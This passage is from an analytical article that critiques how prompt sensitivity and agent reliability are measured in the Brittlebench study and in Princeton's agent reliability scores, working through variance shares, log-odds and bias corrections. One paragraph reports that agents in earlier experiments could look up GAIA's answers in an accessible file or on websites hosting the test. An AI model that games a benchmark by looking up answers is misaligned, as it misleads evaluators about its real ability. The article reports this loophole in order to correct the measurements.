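- *augmentation*, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation, and
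- *paraphrasing*, for which GPT-4o rewrote the questions.

Some of these changes are harsh. By default, each word has a 50 percent chance of getting typos, so the result looks more like very careless typing than a normal rewording.

The main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families and two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many testers do to save computing power, so its results probably understate what it can do.

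Brittlebench used GPT-5 to check whether the changes preserved meaning in 2,400 questions with typos, missing stop words, merged words, or split words, the four changes most likely to cause damage. GPT-5 found lost information in only five. Three experts also labeled a smaller set and agreed with each other 89 percent of the time. That is surprisingly low, because the experts would almost always agree if they saw damage in only about one question in 500. Unless the figure covers only the difficult cases, they must have seen damage much more often than GPT-5 did. Some of the measured sensitivity would then come from questions that had become harder to understand.

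Even a change that preserves meaning can be an unfair test. On the programming problems of HumanEval, word-level changes reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37.2 to 0.9 percent. The model often copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code failed to run. Such errors are weak evidence of whether the model understood the problem.

### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of right-or-wrong results as Wang does, but they use prompt variants instead of repeated runs. Let *p* be the share of prompt variants under which a model gets a given item right. The average of *p* over all items is the model's accuracy, *A*.

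1. Every result is 1 or 0, so squaring it changes nothing. The average of the squares is therefore *A*, and the total variance is *A* − *A*² = *A*(1 − *A*).
2. The item part is the variance of *p* between items, which equals the average of *p*² minus *A*².
3. The prompt part is the average variance within items. An item's results have an average of *p*, so their variance is *p*(1 − *p*), by the same argument as in step 1. Averaged over the items, this equals *A* minus the average of *p*².
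4. When we add the two parts, the average of *p*² cancels out and leaves *A* − *A*², the total variance.

The prompt share is the prompt part divided by *A*(1 − *A*). The table shows this calculation for Model X, the invented model from the first section, which answered six items under three prompts with an accuracy of 2/3.

| Item | *p* | Item part, (*p* − *A*)² | Prompt part, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
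| 1 | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 6 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/9** | **1/9** |

The two parts add up to 2/9, which equals 2/3 × 1/3, and the prompt share is (1/9)/(2/9) = 0.5.

The prompt share equals 1 minus the within-item correlation, *r*. Statisticians use the same relation for grouped data, such as households in villages. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* shows that the correlation between two observations from one group equals the variance of the group averages divided by the total variance. If each item is a group of results, this ratio is the item part of the variance divided by the total.

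The simple calculation gives too low a share when there are few prompts. It gives Model X a share of 0.5, while the flips between pairs of prompts gave 0.75 earlier. The table compares each item's results with their own average, and because the results pull that average toward themselves, they seem to vary less than they do. Multiplying the share by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of prompts, corrects this. For Model X, that gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* includes the same correction in its formula for how far genotypes cluster on farms. With Brittlebench's 15 changes, the correction raises the share by only about 7 percent.

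Dividing by *A*(1 − *A*) removes the main effect of accuracy. Suppose an older model is tested on 100 items and always gets 25 right, always gets 25 wrong, and gets the other 50 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 50 percent, and its prompt share is (0.50 × 0.25)/0.25 = 0.5. A newer model always gets 81 right, always gets one wrong, and gets the other 18 right under half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 90 percent, and its prompt share is still (0.18 × 0.25)/0.09 = 0.5, although the number of items whose result depends on the wording has fallen from 50 to 18.

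The correction isn't perfect. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation within groups depends on how common the outcome is, and recommends estimating it separately for each arm of a trial. The earlier hidden-score calculation showed the same problem. Prompt shares are therefore most trustworthy when the models have similar accuracy.

### Drops and shares disagree about progress

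The table gives the drops in percentage points. For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues took the change that lowered a model's score most on each benchmark and averaged these drops over the six benchmarks. The last column is the average over the four groups.

| Model | Accuracy with unchanged prompts | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
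| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

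Claude Opus 4.5 lost far less than Llama 3.1 8B (2.6 points compared with 11.5), but GPT-5 lost more on average than Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open models, and reject the idea that scale solves the problem.

The prompt shares are more favorable. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, but only somewhat more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 32B, an open model, had the highest average accuracy of all eight models.

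Drops and shares can disagree because a drop measures only the net loss under the worst change in each group, while the share counts every flip, including those that cancel out. Padding is probably another reason, since it lowered the commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the open models' scores by between 5 and 22. The average drop excluding padding is 2.8 points for Claude, 3.0 for Qwen3 32B and 6.6 for GPT-5, so the commercial models no longer have a clear advantage.

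Losses from padding may also have little to do with understanding the question. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put it inside the requested tags. When they added worked examples to the prompt and padded it with quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent, about half of what random guessing would give, so many of its replies must have contained no answer that the scorer could count. This failure matters to anyone whose software reads the replies, but it is the kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found to account for much of the older evidence.

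Better models show no sign of losing less accuracy to word-level changes such as typing errors, whether the loss is measured in points or log-odds. The drops range from 6.5 to 9.4 points. In log-odds, starting from each model's average accuracy, they are 0.35 for Claude, 0.44 for GPT-5 and between 0.30 and 0.45 for the open models. These conversions are rough because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

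The two larger Llama models allow a fairer comparison of generations because they have the same size and developer and almost the same accuracy. From Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, the average drop fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. All of the improvement came from padding and augmentation, while the losses from word-level changes and paraphrasing rose slightly. Six benchmarks are too few to be confident about this. The 95 percent intervals for the padding loss overlap, at 5.6 to 16.4 points for the older model and 2.6 to 13.1 for the newer one.

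Paraphrasing, the change closest to how ordinary users vary a question, barely affected any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may really be robust to it, or that GPT-4o's rewrites may have made the questions more standard and therefore easier.

Brittlebench also ranked the six open models on every benchmark before and after each prompt change, and the order changed in 63 percent of cases. Even a single swap between neighbors counts as a change, though, and with six models it still gives a rank correlation of 0.94. For most prompt changes, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, which corresponds to about two to four swaps. Some of these swaps might have happened without any change of wording, since Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually the larger source of uncertainty when two models answer the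 same questions. Padding had a stronger effect, with average correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines. A leaderboard whose template included extra blank lines could therefore rank these models quite differently.

### One run per prompt

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the prompt part also includes run-to-run noise. An item that a model gets right half the time regardless of wording adds about as much to the prompt part as an item that the model always gets right with half of the wordings and always gets wrong with the rest. The researchers therefore describe the prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

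The bound could be loose. Under Wang's rule of thumb, run-to-run noise makes up half of *A*(1 − *A*), so a model that sampled its replies at random and ignored wording would still have a prompt share of about 0.5, which is what most of the open models scored. The noise was probably smaller here, because Claude ran at a temperature of zero and an appendix describes the runs as deterministic. But GPT-5's replies may well have varied between runs, and a few repeated runs per prompt would have removed the doubt.

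The share also depends on the list of changes, and harsher changes raise it automatically, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. Applying two changes one after the other lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to 45 points, far more than either did alone. A share of one half therefore describes how a model responds to these 15 changes at these settings, and comparing it with a share from another study would make little sense.

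### Pooling favors the hard benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues compute one figure per model by adding up the variance due to prompt wording across all benchmarks and dividing it by the sum of the total variances. Each benchmark's influence on that figure is then proportional to *A*(1 − *A*), which is tiny when the model's accuracy, *A*, is close to 1.

Suppose a model has a prompt share of 0.20 on a hard benchmark with a total variance of 0.25, and 0.67 on a nearly saturated one with a total variance of 0.03. The pooled share is

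(0.20 × 0.25 + 0.67 × 0.03)/(0.25 + 0.03) = 0.070/0.28 = 0.25.

The simple average would be 0.44. The saturated benchmark has only 11 percent of the weight, so its high share almost disappears.

This can create a false trend. An older model could have the same two prompt shares but only 50 percent accuracy on both benchmarks. Each benchmark would then have a total variance of 0.25, so the older model's pooled share would be 0.44. The newer model is just as sensitive to wording on each benchmark, but its pooled share is 0.25 because it has nearly perfect accuracy on one of them. This drop is about as large as the difference between the open and commercial models in Brittlebench.

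Romanou and colleagues report only pooled figures, not each model's share on each benchmark, so we can't tell whether pooling explains that difference. Claude Opus 4.5's scores give some reason to suspect it does. Claude averaged 78.6 percent when every benchmark counted equally, but 92.0 percent in the reasoning experiment, where every question counted equally. MMLU has by far the most questions, so Claude was probably near the ceiling there, although the second figure also leaves out replies from which no answer could be extracted. MMLU would then contribute little to Claude's total, even though it has one of the highest prompt shares of the six benchmarks. But GPQA also has a high share and may have gained weight. Averaging each model's shares with the same fixed weights would avoid the problem, although the share on a nearly saturated benchmark is imprecise because it rests on very few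 errors.

### Are MMLU and GPQA saturated?

Romanou and colleagues also pooled the results by benchmark. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on the other four. They interpret this as a saturation effect, arguing that if many models have reached similar competence on a test, robustness to wording becomes the main remaining difference between them.

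The accuracies in the paper's appendix fit this explanation poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.5 percent over the six benchmarks. If it had scored 95 percent on both MMLU and GPQA, its average on the other four would have been (6 × 43.5 − 2 × 95)/4 = 18 percent, which is worse than guessing. For GPT-5 the same calculation gives 63 percent, so the averages don't rule out saturation for the stronger models. But those models would have little influence on the result, because a model at 50 percent accuracy has more than eight times the total variance of one at 97 percent. A benchmark's pooled share therefore comes mostly from the models that fail often.

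Guessing on hard items is a more natural explanation for GPQA. Suppose a model answers the items it knows correctly under every wording, and on the rest picks one of the four options at random each time the wording changes.

1. A guessed item is right a quarter of the time, so it adds 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 to the prompt part.
2. Guessed items are wrong three quarters of the time and cause all the errors, so they make up (1 − *A*)/(3/4) of the test.
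3. The prompt part is therefore 3/16 × (1 − *A*)/(3/4) = (1 − *A*)/4.
4. Dividing by *A*(1 − *A*) gives a prompt share of 1/(4*A*).

Guessing alone thus pushes the share above one half whenever accuracy is below 50 percent. The nine open models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged 45 percent on GPQA, which would give a share of 0.56. That result would not indicate saturation.

MMLU is harder to explain in this way. The same nine models averaged 76 percent on it, and at that accuracy guessing gives only 0.33, so something else must have contributed, perhaps replies without the required tags. The four remaining benchmarks also show that difficulty doesn't always cause flips. On TruthfulQA, a model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer however the question is phrased. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because a model that reliably gives the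 correct answer will be marked wrong every time.

Results for individual items could settle the question. If guessing causes the flips, most items that flip should be answered correctly under about a quarter of the wordings. If the models have mastered the test and only an occasional change in wording causes an error, those items should be answered correctly under nearly all the wordings.

### Does reasoning help?

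Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to prompt changes. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the six benchmarks with and without an instruction to reason step by step, using unchanged prompts and three word-level changes (typos, missing stop words and extra spaces).

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unchanged prompts | 92.00% | 93.02% |
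| Accuracy, changed prompts | 89.21% | 90.64% |
| Drop | 2.79 points | 2.38 points |
| Errors, unchanged prompts | 8.00% | 6.98% |
| Drop divided by errors | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Reasoning reduced the drop from 2.79 points to 2.38, or by 15 percent. (Brittlebench reports 17 percent, which is the result of dividing the 0.41-point reduction by 2.38 instead of 2.79.) But reasoning also reduced errors on unchanged prompts by 13 percent. For every 100 errors on unchanged prompts, changing the prompts added about 35 errors without reasoning and 34 with it.

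Using log-odds gives nearly the same result. Without reasoning, the changes lowered Claude's log-odds of success by 0.33. The same shift from the higher starting accuracy of 93.02 percent would have lowered accuracy by 2.47 points. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for 0.32 of the 0.41 points, leaving only 0.09 points as a possible gain in robustness.

Romanou and colleagues call the benefit small but treat it as a specific effect on robustness, because a regression found a statistically significant difference between the two drops (*p* = 0.005). The regression measured the drops in percentage points, so the ceiling effect alone could make them differ. With almost 250,000 results, even a difference this small becomes significant.

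Brittlebench suggests that reasoning protects a model only if the altered prompt hasn't made the reasoning itself worse. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated Claude's reasoning 2 to 3 points lower out of 100 when the prompts contained errors, and correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if some questions were both harder to read and harder to solve.

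## Agent reliability scores meant to be independent of accuracy

Brittlebench corrects for accuracy by comparing the variation due to wording with the total variation over all items. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to correct for it within each item, as part of a set of agent scores that they describe as independent of accuracy. That correction failed, and the score that replaced it depends on accuracy again. Their separate score for prompt robustness improved between two generations of Google's models, but the improvement disappears when the losses are converted to log-odds.

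### Two years of agents

The scores use a concept of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They cover consistency (whether repeated runs end the same way), robustness (whether performance survives faults and rewording), predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (whether failures do limited harm). A February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The published version covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

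Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several steps. In τ-bench, the agent helps airline customers, who are played by another model, and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

According to the paper, agents ran every task five times with unchanged instructions, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it, and also received five paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept that style for the rest of the conversation.

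Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Most agents handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but their robustness to paraphrase varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers call their findings tentative in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and suggest that poor reliability may help explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually.

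The published results are also the better guide because the final version closed loopholes in the earlier experiments. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, agents in those experiments could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies of the test. An agent that looks up the answer will be accurate, and the wording of the question will hardly affect its response.

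### A formula that could only count unanimous tasks

Outcome consistency is meant to show whether an agent succeeds or fails on the same task every time. It concerns run-to-run noise rather than rewording, but the arithmetic would be identical with prompt variants in place of runs. The preprint took the variance of each task's results, divided it by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the ratio from 1. The division was supposed to remove the effect of accuracy. Instead, it removed nearly everything:

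1. The preprint used the sample variance, which for *K* runs divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K* and therefore equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1).
2. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) leaves *K*/(*K* − 1). With five runs this is 1.25, whether the task succeeded once or four times.
3. Every task with mixed results therefore scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task with five identical results has no variance and scores 1.

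The average over tasks is then the unanimity rate, which rises as accuracy nears 100 percent. Older results confirm this. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.423, or 11/26, and the matching page for GPT-5.2 (xhigh) gives 0.538, or 14/26.

Four readers independently reported the problem, and the published version acknowledges it. Princeton University blames the *K* − 1 in the sample variance, but that can't be the whole explanation. Dividing by *K* would have made the ratio exactly 1, so every mixed task would still have scored 0. The change that mattered was to the denominator. The new formula divides by 1/4, the largest variance that any right-or-wrong result can have:

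1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/(1/4) = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

A task now scores 1 if all runs agree, 0 if half succeed, and something in between otherwise.

### Why one task is not enough

The replacement gives a sensible scale, but it no longer corrects for accuracy. If every task has a 95 percent chance of success, the score is (1.9 − 1)² = 0.81. If every task has a 60 percent chance, the score is 0.04. The two cases differ only in how many tasks are likely to fail on the next run, since nobody could predict which ones will fail in either case.

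The table compares three invented agents. The original formula's column gives its average result with five runs, and the replacement's column assumes very many runs. The last column is the equivalent of the prompt share of variance, with runs in place of prompts.

| Agent | Accuracy | Original formula | Replacement | Share of variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
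| Solves each task 60% of the time | 60% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Solves each task 95% of the time | 95% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1 |

Only the last column gives the same value to the two agents whose failures are equally unpredictable. For a single task, the chance of success determines the variance, so dividing one by the other leaves no information. Across many tasks, accuracy does not determine how much of the variance is within tasks and how much is between them, and a correction for accuracy can measure that split. Testers should therefore average the variances over tasks before dividing.

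The replacement equals 1 − 4(1 − *r*) × *A*(1 − *A*), where *r* is the within-item correlation and *A* is accuracy. With *r* at 0.5, it is 0.50 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.68 at 80 percent and 0.94 at 97 percent. It also rises as accuracy falls from 50 percent toward zero, and the tracker shows the resulting dip in the middle. The least accurate agent, which averages 16.7 percent over the two benchmarks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for an agent at 50.3 percent and 0.85 for the most accurate agent, at 80.0 percent.

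Outcome consistency thus seems to have improved little partly because the weakest agents failed so consistently. Dividing the variance within tasks by *A*(1 − *A*) gives a better impression of progress. In a new calculation from the tracker's scores, the share of variance within tasks is between 0.20 and 0.29 for the four most accurate agents and between 0.27 and 0.45 for the other eleven. These figures are rough because they average two benchmarks of different difficulty, but they suggest that the consistency of repeated runs has improved more than the published score shows.

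### Too few runs

The replacement is also too high when there are few runs, because a handful of results can agree by luck. With *K* runs, it exceeds the true value by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* on average. A task with a 60 percent chance of success should score 0.04, but with five runs it will score 0.04 + 0.96/5 = 0.23 on average. The bias is largest for tasks with a success rate near 50 percent and is zero for those that always succeed or always fail.

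Multiplying 1 − score by *K*/(*K* − 1) removes the bias. This is the same correction as for Brittlebench's prompt share, and it is equivalent to restoring the sample variance that Princeton University dropped while keeping the new denominator. Princeton defends the change by arguing that the score should describe the observed runs, not estimate the results of others. But anyone choosing an agent cares about future runs, and scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable without the correction.

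The τ-bench results on the dashboard don't fit the five runs that the paper describes. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5 percent. Five runs of 26 tasks would give 130 results, and the closest possible accuracies would be 79.2 percent (103 successes) and 80.0 percent (104 successes). Three runs would give 78 results, and 62 successes would round to 79.5 percent.

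With three runs, a mixed task can only have succeeded once or twice, and (2*p* − 1)² is 1/9 in both cases. The average is therefore

1 − (8/9) × share of mixed tasks.

GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 corresponds to mixed outcomes on exactly five of the 26 tasks. On this benchmark, the repaired score is again a rescaled count of unanimous tasks. Removing the bias would lower GPT-5.5's score from 0.829 to 0.744.

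### Counting successes or counting errors

Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness by dividing accuracy with paraphrased instructions by accuracy with the original ones, and they cap the ratio at 1. Suppose paraphrasing lowers an agent's accuracy from 99 to 97 percent. The ratio is 0.98, which looks excellent, although the number of errors has tripled. A fall from 60 to 58.8 percent also gives 0.98, but the number of errors grows by only 3 percent. The loss in log-odds is 1.12 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so two agents can get the same score even when their losses in log-odds differ by a factor of more than 20.

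Counting errors instead creates the opposite problem. If wording lowers the log-odds by a small amount *d*,

- successes are multiplied by about 1 − (1 − *A*) × *d*, which moves toward 1 as accuracy rises, and
- errors are multiplied by about 1 + *A* × *d*, which moves away from 1 as accuracy rises.

An agent that becomes more accurate while staying equally sensitive to wording will therefore seem more robust when judged by its success ratio and less robust when judged by its error ratio. The loss in log-odds combines the two measures, as it equals the logarithm of the error ratio minus the logarithm of the success ratio.

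For an agent that acts without supervision, counting errors is arguably more natural than counting successes. The engineering standards that inspired the study count errors, and the paper cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a disturbance raised that rate to one per thousand hours, the ratio of safe hours would still be 0.999.

The choice changes the apparent trend. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists accuracy and prompt robustness for four Gemini models on GAIA. The last three columns are new calculations from those two numbers.

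| Model | Accuracy | Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrases | Errors multiplied by | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.82 | 43.1% | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.69 | 32.2% | 1.27 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.86 | 65.5% | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.88 | 69.7% | 1.46 | 0.50 |

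Both newer models are more robust than both older ones when measured by the published ratio, which rises from an average of 0.76 to 0.87. They are less robust when measured by the growth in errors. The average loss in log-odds is 0.50 for the older pair and 0.51 for the newer pair.

Run-to-run noise gives each loss a standard error of somewhat less than 0.1, so the differences between individual models could easily be noise. But if sensitivity to wording had halved between generations, the averages should show it. This evidence suggests that Google's newer agents lose fewer tasks to paraphrasing because they are more accurate, and that they are about as sensitive to it as before.

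### What the cap does to noisy results

The cap at 1 hides paraphrases that help the agent, although a gain from rewording is as much a form of sensitivity as a loss. Rewording can easily produce such gains by accident. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

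The cap also turns noise into an apparent loss. If an agent ignores wording completely, chance will push its ratio above 1 about as often as below. The cap lowers every ratio above 1 to exactly 1 but doesn't raise the ones below, so the average ends up below 1. For roughly normal noise, the shortfall is about 0.4 times the ratio's standard deviation.

The shortfall depends on accuracy because the noise is divided by the number of successes. With three runs per task, the noise variance in an agent's total successes equals the number of mixed tasks, *m*. Comparing two totals doubles the variance, so with *S* successes the ratio has a standard deviation of about √(2*m*)/*S*. The table applies this formula to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

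| Model | Successes in 78 runs | Mixed tasks | Reported prompt robustness | Expected if wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 6 | 0.872 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 5 | 1.000 | 0.98 |

Three agents unaffected by prompt wording would have average scores of 0.91, 0.97 and 0.98, which looks like steady progress. Leaving the ratio uncapped would avoid this.

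The reported scores don't follow that pattern, because with so few tasks they depend mostly on chance. One task is 3.8 percent of a 26-task test. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail a task it had solved in all three runs, prompt robustness falls by 3/62 = 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and by 3/16 = 0.19 for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku failed about four fifths of the time, so its perfect score is very weak evidence of how it reacts to wording.

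The rise from 0.872 for GPT-5.2 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.2's score is consistent with a fall from 47 successes to 41, or the loss of two tasks. Noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √12 = 3.5 successes, so a loss of six or more would occur about one time in 20 even if wording had no effect. GPT-5.5's perfect score shows only that gains offset any losses.

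### How accuracy enters the overall score

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is separate because an average could hide rare disasters. Predictability depends on accuracy even more directly than outcome consistency does. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and its result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports full confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

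Overall reliability is 0.69 for the least accurate of the 15 agents and 0.85 for the most accurate. Predictability, which makes up a third of the overall score, rises from 0.43 to 0.81 between the same two agents and accounts for 0.13 of the 0.16 difference. Across all 15 agents, overall reliability correlates with accuracy at 0.92. More accurate agents may well be more reliable, but a score built this way would correlate strongly with accuracy even if they were not.

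The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how improvement is measured. Between the same two agents, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by only 16, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. Reliability still lags when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, but by much less. Errors fall by 76 percent, from 83.3 to 20.0 percent of runs, while the distance from perfect reliability falls by 52 percent, from 0.31 to 0.15.

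### Would perfect accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is consistent and that no paraphrase can make it fail. But they call the argument "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep building harder tests. Two agents with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find and fix the problem or avoid using it for those tasks, but they can't do either if its failures are random.

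Results for the newest models in the study support the first part of this reply. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives accuracies of 62.8 percent on GAIA and 79.5 percent on τ-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.2 and 82.1 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.2 and 80.8 percent. These agents fail about 18 to 37 percent of the time, which leaves plenty of failures to study. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, also runs models on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor. Its *τ²-Bench* page listed a leading score of 80.0 percent on November 20, 2026, so those tasks are not fully solved either.

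Systems built to do well on GAIA score closer to its ceiling. Steel.dev, which collects published benchmark results, lists 92.36 percent accuracy for the best one. At that accuracy, *A*(1 − *A*) is 0.071, compared with 0.234 for GPT-5.5 in the Princeton experiment. With the same within-item correlation, the more accurate system would flip less than a third as often as GPT-5.5.

Higher accuracy makes flips rarer well before an agent reaches the limit, so the reply is also wrong to treat the limit as relevant only at that point. Reliability is worth measuring, contrary to the objection, but the objection is right that there is a problem with scores that don't correct for accuracy.

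Comparing agents of similar accuracy avoids most of that problem, and the tracker's results suggest that such agents differ in reliability. Three agents have an average accuracy between 49.9 and 52.8 percent, but their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.73 and their prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the least consistent runs is the most robust to paraphrase. Among the three agents between 79.0 and 80.0 percent, the ranges shrink to 0.81 to 0.87 for consistency and 0.85 to 0.90 for robustness. With so few agents, the narrower ranges could be due to chance, but a ceiling effect would also produce them.

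## How the choice of prompts changes measured sensitivity

Sensitivity figures from different kinds of prompts aren't comparable, even after a perfect correction for accuracy. A model's standard deviation across prompts depends on the population of prompts, which researchers choose when they decide what may vary and how often.

Suppose a model scores 80 percent when letters label the answer options and 60 percent when Roman numerals do, and nothing else about the prompt affects the score. If half of the prompts use Roman numerals, the standard deviation of scores across prompts is 10 points. If one prompt in 20 uses them, the standard deviation is 20 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4 points, and if none do, it is zero.

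In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) calls the choice of prompts a substantive decision rather than a technical one. Paraphrases that change the scoring criteria inflate the measured error, and near-identical paraphrases hide it. Messing requires all variants to keep the same answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, but Kishore lists output format among the irrelevant features that testers should vary. This disagreement matters because output format has caused some of the largest reported effects.

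### The range grows with the number of prompts

Adding a prompt can widen the range of accuracies but never narrow it, so studies with more prompts tend to report larger ranges. For normally distributed accuracies, SAS's *D2 Function* gives a formula for the average range. A value *x* lies between the lowest and highest of *n* accuracies unless all of them are above it or all are below it. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one accuracy is below *x*, the chance that *x* lies inside the range is

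1 − (1 − Φ(*x*))^*n* − Φ(*x*)^*n*.

Integrating this chance over all values of *x* gives the average length of the range. The table uses values from Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* and, for 100 prompts or more, from SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*.

| Number of prompts | Average range, in standard deviations | Average range if the standard deviation is 2 points |
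|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

If one team tests an older model with 100 prompts and another tests a newer model with five, the newer model's range will be about half as large even if both models are equally sensitive. Dividing each range by the figure in the middle column removes most of this bias, but only if the accuracies are roughly normal. The accuracies in the Roman-numeral example aren't. If one prompt in 20 uses Roman numerals, a random set of five prompts has a 77 percent chance of containing none, which gives a range of zero. A set of 100 will almost always contain at least one, which gives a range of 20 points.

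### How FormatSpread searched for extremes

The 76-point figure that researchers often quote as evidence of prompt sensitivity is a range of this kind. It comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks. The researchers kept the instructions and questions the same and varied only the formatting: the capitalization of labels such as "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing, and the numbering of options.

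Testing every format on every item would have taken too much computation, so the FormatSpread method searches for the best and worst formats, using half of its budget for each.

1. Each format's accuracy starts as a beta distribution, which is wide because there are few results so far.
2. In every round, the program draws one random value from each distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of items.
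3. It updates that format's distribution with the results and repeats the process.

The method gives most of the tests to promising formats. With 320 formats and 51,200 tests, it estimated the range to within 1 point. Splitting the tests evenly, at 160 per format, gave an estimate that was off by 4 points.

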